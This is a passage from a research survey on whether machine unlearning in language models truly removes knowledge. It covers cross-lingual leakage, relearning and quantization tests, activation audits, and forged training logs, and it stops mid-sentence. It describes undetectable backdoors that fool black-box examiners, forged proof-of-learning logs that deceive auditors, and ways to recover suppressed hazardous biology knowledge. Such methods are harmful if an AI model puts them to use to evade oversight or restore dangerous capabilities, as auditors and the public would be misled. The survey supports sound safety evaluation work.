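Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, ran unlearning on Llama 3 in English to remove its knowledge of 20 TOFU authors, then asked about them in other languages. The model passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. When they ran the unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently elsewhere. However, a model can fail TOFU's test even if it no longer gives the right answers.

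Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues measured correct answers directly in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). They taught Qwen2.5-7B the invented facts in one language, trained it to say "I don't know" in the same or another language, and then questioned it. After learning the facts in German, the model scored 90 out of 100 on German questions about the authors it was meant to forget. Unlearning in German lowered that score by 86 points, but unlearning in English lowered it by only 41. When the model had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning in English did not change its Chinese score of 82.

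Switching languages doesn't always help an attacker, though. When the model had both learned and unlearned the facts in English, Russian questions recovered almost nothing, because the model could hardly answer them even before unlearning. The danger is greatest when a model was trained on the same material in several languages, which may well be the case for a subject with an international literature.

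Developers can reduce this weakness once they know about it. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), a method designed for multilingual unlearning ranked first in 72 of 84 comparisons on languages that had not been used for unlearning. This is better evidence than success on the training languages, but a method can outrank other imperfect methods and still leave some of the knowledge accessible. The tests also cover only translation, and a user may try another way to extract the knowledge. Lizzo and Heck accept that no set of experiments, including their own, can certify that information is inaccessible.

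### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for classifiers, no practical strategy for choosing test questions can always make up for their limited number. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

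The proof for black-box tests applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge with a realistic amount of computing. An examiner without the key can query both the original model and the backdoored one and still not find a single input on which they disagree. Checking accuracy on fresh examples won't help either, because the two models will score the same.

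For some simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the weights and the training data. The proofs of this stronger result don't cover every model, and they assume that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve, such as some involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends results of this kind to language models.

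A dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that hides a model's knowledge of virology from everyone except the people who hold the key. The theorem gives no reason to think that RMU or gradient ascent would leave such a backdoor by accident, so it is little help in judging whether a well-meaning laboratory's model is safe. It matters much more to a regulator, who may be testing the model because the developer's word isn't enough. If the regulator can only query the model, a clean result still depends on trusting the developer not to have planted a backdoor.

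### Same answers, different weights

Even an honest developer can produce a model whose answers look right while its weights still hold the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, under conditions that heavily favoured the black-box examiner. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone to serve as the reference for a model that should forget Korean.

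The researchers then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until almost no difference remained. An examiner comparing the two models' outputs on such text would have concluded that the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference did.

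As a control, a third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same reference outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Both imitators had learned to give the same answers, so the bilingual model probably learned Korean faster because of what remained in its weights. The experiment gave the same result for models that were supposed to forget multiplication and division.

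The match was very close but not perfect, and the team could check it only on a sample of text. An examiner who could ask unlimited questions and see exact probabilities might have found some trace of the Korean. In practice, the examiner would need to know where to look, and few examiners have a reference model for comparison.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined the activations of models that had unlearned parts of TOFU and MUSE. Using these activations, a linear classifier could still identify the texts that were supposed to be forgotten, even for models with good forget-quality scores. A classifier might also succeed on a retrained model, though, because that model could react differently to texts it has trained on and texts it hasn't. Their more telling finding is that the information shared by the original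 and unlearned models' activations is associated with greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made the comparison for hazardous biology, with models about 70 times as large as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. They pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same architecture and 550 billion tokens of training. One of them, the baseline, trained on the full corpus. The others were filtered models, which trained on the corpus after the team had taken out documents about dangerous biology. The filter worked as follows:

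1. A large language model read about 15,000 of the hazardous biology papers collected for WMDP and extracted technical terms from them. After checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. The filter flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of these terms.
3. The strong version of the filter removed everything it had flagged. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage, which had a larger share of scientific text.
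4. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned the ones that seemed harmless. In that stage it removed only 5.0%.

The team preferred removing too much to removing too little. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

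For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues suppressed the baseline model's hazardous knowledge with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU. Circuit breaking trains small components added to several layers. These components leave the model's activations for harmless text roughly unchanged and turn its activations for hazardous text in an unrelated direction. The team also tried a version with adversarial training, which trains the model to resist attempts to bring the unwanted behaviour back.

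The researchers now had models that had seen very little of the material and models that had learned it and then had it suppressed, so they could check whether a black-box test can distinguish the two.

### A flaw in the questions

The team first had to deal with a weakness in WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw the options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three chose the right answer.

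O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other shows the model only the question, scores each of the four answers separately, and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This version also drops 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those whose answer is "Both A and C".

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 | Options hidden |
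|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The strongly filtered model scored 40% on the full set of questions but did no better than chance when the options were hidden. Much of that 40% probably reflects skill at multiple-choice tests, so someone who saw only that score might overestimate how much dangerous knowledge the filter had left behind.

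Because of this flaw, a model that knew no dangerous biology but could still take a test should score well above 25% on these questions. When RMU brings a model down to 25% or 30%, it has probably disrupted how the model handles biology questions in general, as the loss of safe biology in Diamant and colleagues' tests also suggests. A chance-level score therefore suggests that the model differs from a retrained reference, even though it counts as a success on WMDP.

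### Similar scores, opposite results after fine-tuning

On the stricter tests, the filtered and suppressed models performed similarly. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did when the options were hidden. Neither harmed general abilities much. With 16 example questions and answers before each question, the circuit-broken models revealed less than the filtered ones, but the filtered models resisted automatically optimised prompts better on average. Nobody could have told from these results which models had never learned the material.

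The team then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change, but in the circuit-broken models the suppression quickly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge came back.

Both kinds of model were given the same articles. If the answers had come from the articles, the filtered models would have learned them too. The suppressed models must therefore have still had the hazardous knowledge in their weights when they passed the black-box tests.

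O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the subject, training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from WMDP's hazardous papers. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. The team notes that this amount of training is still not very large, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. However, an attacker may find good hazardous text harder to obtain than computing power.

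This evidence comes from proxy questions about biology and from models of one size with no chatbot training, so it can't show how often suppression hides knowledge in larger commercial models. But it does provide a clear case of models with similar scores and different knowledge, and one such case is enough to show that black-box scores can't establish removal. The filtered models are also a reasonable stand-in for a retrained reference, because they have the same architecture and amount of training as the baseline and differ mainly in the documents removed.

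### When questions are enough

Black-box tests can still refute a claim of removal, often with little effort. If a developer says that a model can't explain a procedure, but the model explains it correctly and in detail whenever someone asks in Hindi, the claim is false, and an examiner can show this without access to the weights. Refuting a claim under the retraining standard takes more work, because the examiner has to show that the unlearned model succeeds more often than a retrained one would.

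Asking questions may also be the right way to test a model that people can reach only through a company's interface. Its users can't fine-tune it on Wikipedia or read its activations. If no prompt they could realistically find gets dangerous help, what the weights contain makes little practical difference to them. Yoon and colleagues agree that methods that don't aim to match a retrained model should be judged by their own stated aims.

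Lizzo and Heck consider a version of this argument, that a fixed benchmark is good enough when wider testing costs too much. They reply that a pass then supports only a claim about that benchmark. This seems right, but the developer can still make a useful claim. If the attempts resemble what attackers do, "None of 3 million attempts of the following kinds succeeded" is a meaningful statement about a service, though not about what the model knows.

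Suppression can also keep a model from using hazardous information it is given, which filtering can't do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still understand the abstracts, but the circuit-broken models often couldn't use the answers. This could matter for a chatbot that can search the web, although a person who can find the abstract could also just read it. The researchers add that a company might welcome a filtered model's ability to use supplied information, since the company could open a restricted library to trusted scientists only.

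The case for relying on questions depends on the interface being the only way to reach the model. It fails if someone steals the weights or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. The WikiText result suggests that even a routine update by the company, on text unrelated to biology, could undo the suppression. If the company applies RMU just before release, as Li and colleagues proposed, it will have to reapply it and repeat the black-box tests after every later update, because a clean result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

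## What do tests with access to the weights add?

An examiner who has the weights can train the model further and see whether the hazardous knowledge returns. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, only the suppressed models regained that knowledge.

In a relearning test of this kind, the examiner trains the model on text that can't teach the answers and checks whether the answers return. This training may bring back a fact the model is only suppressing, but a model that doesn't know the fact can learn it only from text that contains or implies it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an early study of such tests, assumes that the relearning text gives no direct information about the test questions. That is hard to arrange for a subject like virology, where a passage about one technique may well help with a question about another.

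### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by choosing facts that nobody could work out from one another. They began with a definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine that the true answer, and so the training data, had been different. An unlearning procedure has fully removed the answer if the weights it produces would have had the same probability distribution either way:

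I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. This standard applies to facts rather than documents, so even a model retrained on only the retain set would fail it if that set contained the date.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment:

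1. Collect 785 independent facts and divide them at random into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining should weaken any general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the last 157 facts, because the facts are unrelated. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

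They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four kinds of facts: the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge from MMLU (split by subject area instead of at random), WMDP questions, and invented birthdays that they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity remained after a strict filter removed those that had overlapping facts or tested a skill. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on other text, and training on wrong answers.

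The researchers measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 57%, which is still 80% of the original's margin over guessing.

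Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test works. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. For comparison, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones.

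They report no such check for WMDP. This is a weakness because the longest answer to its biology questions is often the right one, and retraining on hundreds of questions in the same format might teach a model to choose it. But the model also recovered the facts in the questions about years, which have no long answers.

The invented birthdays gave a different result. Retraining recovered most of them after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, even a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a "recovery rate" of about 31%, so retraining recovered almost nothing in those cases. (An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays, but a reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that some names appeared twice with different dates.) Facts learned in fine-tuning may therefore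 be much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, although one dataset can't show whether the difference came from the fine-tuning or from the facts being invented. Since TOFU and MUSE both add their material by fine-tuning, success on either is weak evidence that a method can remove virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

### How fast is suspiciously fast?

A simpler relearning test is to train the model on the material it was supposed to forget and measure how quickly its score recovers. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline. If a model answers virology questions well after 50 steps of training, the knowledge may have remained in its weights, or the model may just be capable enough to learn it quickly.

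An experiment with image classifiers shows how much a model with no hidden knowledge can learn during a test. Jeon and colleagues froze the inner layers of several unlearned models, replaced the final layer with an untrained one and trained it on 2% of the data. Some of the models then recognised over 82% of test images from the class they were supposed to have forgotten. The retrained reference, whose inner layers had never been trained on that class, reached up to 41%, while guessing would have scored 10%. Without the reference, an examiner could easily have taken 41% as evidence that unlearning had failed.

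*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) accordingly takes a retrained model as the ideal. Fine-tuning that model on harmless data should not recover the target, whereas fine-tuning unlearned models on such data tends to recover it. Lee, Foote and colleagues had such a reference in their Korean experiment, so they could compare the bilingual model's relearning speed with that of a model trained only on English.

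Without a reference, some recoveries are still more convincing than others. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters, forget research abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. They then fine-tuned it on everything it had been told to forget:

| | Accuracy on forgotten text | Accuracy on retained text |
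|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After gentle unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| After relearning | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| After aggressive unlearning | about 0% | about 0% |
| After relearning | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The return to 80.0% is weak evidence of suppression because the model had just trained on that text, but the return to 65.0% is much better evidence because the relearning data didn't include the retained text.

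The two unlearned models also seemed similarly damaged when judged by their outputs, but only one could recover through relearning. Xu and colleagues could tell them apart before any relearning by measuring how far unlearning had shifted the activations from their original positions, averaged over the layers. The average shift was about 12 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't.

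Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that was both permanent and limited to its target. They came closest with a method that changes only the most influential parameters. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten text to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised that only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retained text also fell, by 14 points. They call this case "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the fine-tuning used none of the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

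Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations add so much new information to the model that they reteach it what was removed, which would make successful unlearning look like a failure. They recommend adding as little information as possible. Testing on facts that the relearning data leaves out avoids much of this problem. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered none of the forgotten questions correctly after unlearning, but fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set raised its accuracy on the remaining questions to over 60% in the worst case.

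### Do these tests predict what prompts can do?

Tests on the weights could be useful even to a company that keeps its weights private, if they predicted which models will reveal hazardous knowledge in response to prompts that nobody has tried yet. Otherwise, the company may not care what fine-tuning reveals, because its users can't fine-tune the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare using these tests to testing a building under a heavier load than it will ever carry.

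They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model from each, and added one published model, for 65 models in total. They tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six "tampering" attacks, which change the weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the best versions. Representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, ELM trains the model to respond as if it knew little about the subject, and TAR trains it to resist later fine-tuning.

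| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. A little of the gain could be new learning, because some of the attacks trained on biology papers and Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the subject. But one step on 64 examples seems far too little to teach the answers to such a wide range of questions.

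On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that the rest of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A model that withstands fine-tuning would therefore probably withstand prompt attacks too.

A model that fails the fine-tuning test may still resist prompts. Representation rerouting gave way completely to fine-tuning but hardly at all to prompts, so a company that ran only the fine-tuning test would learn that the knowledge was still there but not whether its users could reach it. The inference from resisting fine-tuning to resisting prompts also lacks a good example. Only TAR largely resisted fine-tuning, and it damaged the model so badly that the model's score on a test of conversational writing fell from 78% to 12%.

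Milder forms of tampering, such as fine-tuning on Wikipedia, were better at ranking the models by their vulnerability to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks using its results under four other attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering. The improvement is modest, and it comes from 65 versions of one model, many saved from the same run.

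### Recovery by rounding

Knowledge can also return without any training. People often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had unlearned the MUSE texts. When the unlearning method tried to protect the model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

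The explanation is arithmetical. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is:

Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so the rounded values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 0.5. If the weight is equally likely to start anywhere between two rounding boundaries, it has a 2% chance of crossing one with 4 bits and a 32% chance with 8 bits. If it doesn't cross a boundary, it rounds to the same value as before. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the rest of the model, so rounding can erase enough of these changes to make the unlearned model nearly identical to the rounded original, as *QUAIL* (2026) also explains. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect, as the arithmetic suggests.

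Zhang and colleagues also rounded the weights of MUSE's retrained reference model, which gives this experiment a control that many relearning tests lack. The scores again measure word overlap, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Reciting Harry Potter: before → after 4-bit rounding | Questions on forgotten news: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 63.9 → 54.4 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 → 13.6 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
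| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other predictions | 13.0 → 75.6 | 27.1 → 50.9 |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 36.6 → 53.7 |

Both unlearned models reproduced about as much of the books as the reference before rounding, but five times as much afterwards. Rounding is a calculation on the model, so by the post-processing rule, a procedure certified at a small ε could not regularly produce such a gap.

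Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to make larger changes in the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This lowered the gradient-ascent model's recitation after rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but with another unlearning method it cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Some newer methods are more robust to rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised its model's score on the forgotten news from about 19 to 29, still below the reference's 33.

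Passing this test is weak evidence that a model has lost the hazardous knowledge. A weight only has to change enough to round to a different value, and that can happen even if further training could restore everything the model lost.

### Reading the model without retraining it

Other tests leave the weights alone and examine the activations. Goel and colleagues asked how much information about the forget set the original and unlearned models share. They trained two simple classifiers, one on each model's activations, to decide whether a text belonged to the forget set, and pushed the two towards giving the same predictions. Their estimate of the shared information, which they call residual knowledge, is:

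residual knowledge = H(Y) − average loss of the two classifiers

Y records whether the text is in the forget set, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the activations. If half the texts are in the forget set, H(Y) is one bit. If the classifiers can then only guess, their loss is also one bit, so the residual knowledge is zero.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. The retrained reference had 0.002, which answers the worry that a retrained model might also score highly. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership-inference attack. Residual knowledge therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in attack success, which makes the audit a useful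 warning but a poor substitute for running the attack.

RMU's low score shows where such an audit can go wrong. Of the three unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested, RMU was the only one after which retraining recovered even the birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU scrambles activations, and Goel and colleagues' classifiers use only activations. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on their own RMU model had the same limitation. They detected little, but when Deeb and Roger retrained the published model on some of the WMDP questions, it regained most of its lost accuracy on the others.

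Jeon and colleagues' measure, the information difference index (IDI), covers several layers and builds the retrained reference into the formula. At each layer, they train a small network to tell from the activations whether an image belongs to the forget set, and use its success to estimate the mutual information, I. They then add up the differences over the layers:

IDI = Σ(I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ(I_original − I_retrained)

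An IDI of 0 means that the model matches the reference, 1 means that it matches the original model, and a negative value means that its layers reveal less than the reference's do. When two methods were used to make a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class, SALUN scored 0.94 and SCRUB scored −0.06, although both resulting models were about 95% accurate on the other classes. On a larger image dataset, one method came close to the reference on a membership-inference test but had an IDI of 0.70.

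Jeon and colleagues tested only image classifiers. If no retrained model exists, they suggest using another unlearned model as the reference, but a score of 0 then means only that the two models are equally good or equally bad.

Activation tests can also give false alarms. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about 20 authors must still recognise their names, so a classifier could pick out questions about them even if the model had lost every fact. A classifier may also find a pattern in the activations that later layers don't use. Goel and colleagues treat a high score as enough to fail an unlearned model, which is reasonable under the retraining standard because the reference model scores almost zero. For hazardous knowledge, a high score is a reason to run a relearning test, because a model can recognise a subject without being able to help with it.

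### When nothing comes back

A failed attempt at recovery is evidence only about the methods and amount of training used. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger searched more widely than usual for training settings that would overcome it, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that TAR's developers had found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Defences like these can slow relearning without removing any knowledge, which is another reason not to rely on relearning speed.

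*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that withstands relearning attacks. It first edits the model to weaken the target knowledge, then fine-tunes it to behave like the original on other subjects, undoing any update that would raise the target answers above a fixed limit. The result is encouraging, but RepNoise also looked robust until it was tested with other settings.

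Retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others works when the model suppresses many facts in the same way, so that undoing the suppression for some undoes it for the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a model hid each fact in a different place, their test might recover nothing even though every fact was still there. They also can't apply it to a skill such as programming, because practising half of a skill helps with the other half.

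The length of fine-tuning also matters. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can keep training for as long as they can pay for the computing, and can try again with different data whenever an attempt fails.

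## Can removal be proved from the finished model, or only from how it was trained?

Every test so far starts from a finished model, so a clean result always leaves open the possibility that a better test would have found something. A developer could instead offer a record of the training run, showing that it never used the 200 virology papers. If the record is genuine, the model was retrained without the papers, and nobody needs to search its weights for traces of them. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a developer can sometimes rewrite the record of the original run to omit the papers without changing the model at all.

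### How to rewrite a training log

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, averages the gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. A scheme called proof-of-learning keeps a log of this process, with a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), the batch and settings such as the learning rate. A checker repeats each step from its checkpoint and compares the result with the next one. The log is valid if, at every step i:

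distance between w_(i+1) and g(w_i, B_i) ≤ τ

Here w_i is the checkpoint, B_i is the batch, g is one training step and τ is a small tolerance, needed because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different computers.

A forging map turns one valid training log into another by replacing every batch that contains a forgotten example with a batch from the retain set, while leaving the checkpoints unchanged.

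Suppose a model has a single weight w, trained to match the numbers in its data. The loss on a number x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. If w is 4, the learning rate is 0.1 and the batch is {3, 7}, the gradients are 1 and −3, which average −1, and the weight moves to 4.1. Someone then asks the developer to delete the 7. The batch {4, 6} has gradients of 0 and −2, which also average −1 and move the weight to 4.1. The developer can log {4, 6} instead, and a checker who repeats the step will find nothing wrong. Even {4, 6.1}, which gives 4.105, passes if the checker's tolerance is at least 0.005.

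In a real network, the replacement batch has to match the average gradient for millions or billions of weights at once. Large batches make this easier. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples has a variance of σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality gives:

Pr[batch average is more than τ from the overall mean] ≤ σ²/(bτ²)

Two batches that are both within τ of the mean are within 2τ of each other, so one can stand in for the other. With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, at most 10% of batches of 1,000 are more than τ from the mean, and at most 0.1% of batches of 100,000. Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches grow, the probability that a whole log can be forged approaches 1. Their theorem assumes that the original and replacement examples are random draws from the same source, but a set of virology papers is not a random draw. It also lets the developer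 choose the batch size and keep collecting data indefinitely.

They tried forging on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. For a step whose batch included the image to be deleted, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick a random sample of the other training images.
2. Assemble many random batches from that sample.
3. Keep the batch whose update lands closest to the next checkpoint in the log.

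With batches of 1,000 images, the forged update differed from the checkpoint by about 10⁻⁶. When the attack could choose from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Thudi and colleagues tested a random sample of steps and did not rewrite a complete log. However, the method needs only one gradient calculation per candidate batch, and the developer has to forge only the steps that used the deleted image.

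### What the argument defeats

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level", and that no property of the weights can show whether it happened. Their argument rules out the definition that a model has unlearned some data if its weights could have come from training without them. When forging is possible, meaning that training on other data could have produced the same weights, the original model already meets that definition, and the developer can answer every deletion request without changing the model.

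Certified removal is stricter than this, because it compares probabilities. Suppose the original training produces models of a certain kind in 30% of runs, and retraining without the deleted data produces them in one run in a million. Such a model could have arisen without the data, but a developer who returns the original model unchanged would need e^ε to be at least 300,000, or an ε of about 12.6, to satisfy the definition with a negligible δ. A forged log shows that training without the data could have produced the model, but not how likely that was.

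Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also bias the choice of batches so that each forged history comes up exactly as often as the original histories it replaces. The two distributions of checkpoints would then match. But this changes the training algorithm, and the strict definition compares the unlearned model with ordinary retraining, which draws its batches by a fixed rule. The looser definitions allow other reference algorithms, but only ones that work from the retain set alone. The biased sampler doesn't qualify because it needs the deleted data to set its bias.

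So the definition of certified removal still holds, but neither the final weights nor a log the developer wrote can establish that the developer followed a certified procedure. Thudi and colleagues similarly think certified methods offer rigorous guarantees but need someone to verify that the developer ran them.

Forging is also less of a threat to a safety team than to a person who wants their records deleted, because it changes only the training log. If the original model contained knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, that knowledge remains after the log is forged, and a relearning test is just as likely to find it.

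### Would a careful checker notice?

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argue that forged steps are not really equal to the originals. They give conditions that a checker can test at a particular checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other batch of the available data gives the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. In a summary of the work, Baluta compares unforgeability to collision resistance in cryptography, where nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

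The two groups disagree because Thudi and colleagues accept a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues accept none. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models are noticeably different. A checker who replayed the whole run from the beginning would therefore expose a forger, but one who restarts from each saved checkpoint prevents the errors from accumulating.

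Baluta and colleagues' rule requires recalculated training steps to match the originals exactly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recalculations differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics cards often use whichever order runs fastest at the time. Repeating LeNet's training steps on the same card gave errors of around 10⁻⁸. With the automatic choice of order switched off, the error was exactly zero on the same card but about 10⁻⁶ on a different model of card.

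Thudi and colleagues' forged steps had an error of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times that of honest steps rerun on the same card, so a checker who used the developer's hardware and a strict tolerance would catch them. A checker using a different card might reject an honest log at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let the honest log pass, and perhaps the forged one too.

Forging is also harder when the developer has to replace more of a batch. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example, the forged errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones in two of the three number formats they tested. In the third, bfloat16, which stores numbers less precisely, they were still about 100 times as large. But when only one example in 100 had to be replaced and the model used bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. Results also varied a lot over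 the course of training. Early on, gradients are large and good substitutes are hard to find. Once the model has a low loss on an example, its gradient is small, so swapping it for another low-loss example changes little.

Language models are probably closer to the forger's best case, because developers usually train them in bfloat16, with thousands of passages in a batch, and most documents appear about once. Two hundred papers scattered through a pretraining corpus would mostly fall in different batches, each making up a tiny part of its batch. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, and their only transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) had about 660,000.

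A developer might also look for an exact match by inventing new training examples. For a batch of one, Suliman and colleagues prove that this can't work in a standard fully connected classifier, because two different examples never give the same gradient. For larger batches, they find infinitely many solutions whenever

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

where d is the number of values in each input, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of units in the network's first hidden layer. The left side counts the values the forger can change, and the right side counts the conditions those changes must meet. With 784-pixel images, a batch of 32 and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 values to change and 6,528 conditions. The catch is that the solutions usually aren't real images, because their pixels fall outside the allowed range or between the allowed values. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding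 valid ones may be computationally infeasible. Text would seem harder still, since the forger needs actual words.

A later answer comes from Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*. They ask how much of the space of possible examples could replace a given one, and prove, under some assumptions about the smoothness of the model, that the share shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((d − r)/2)

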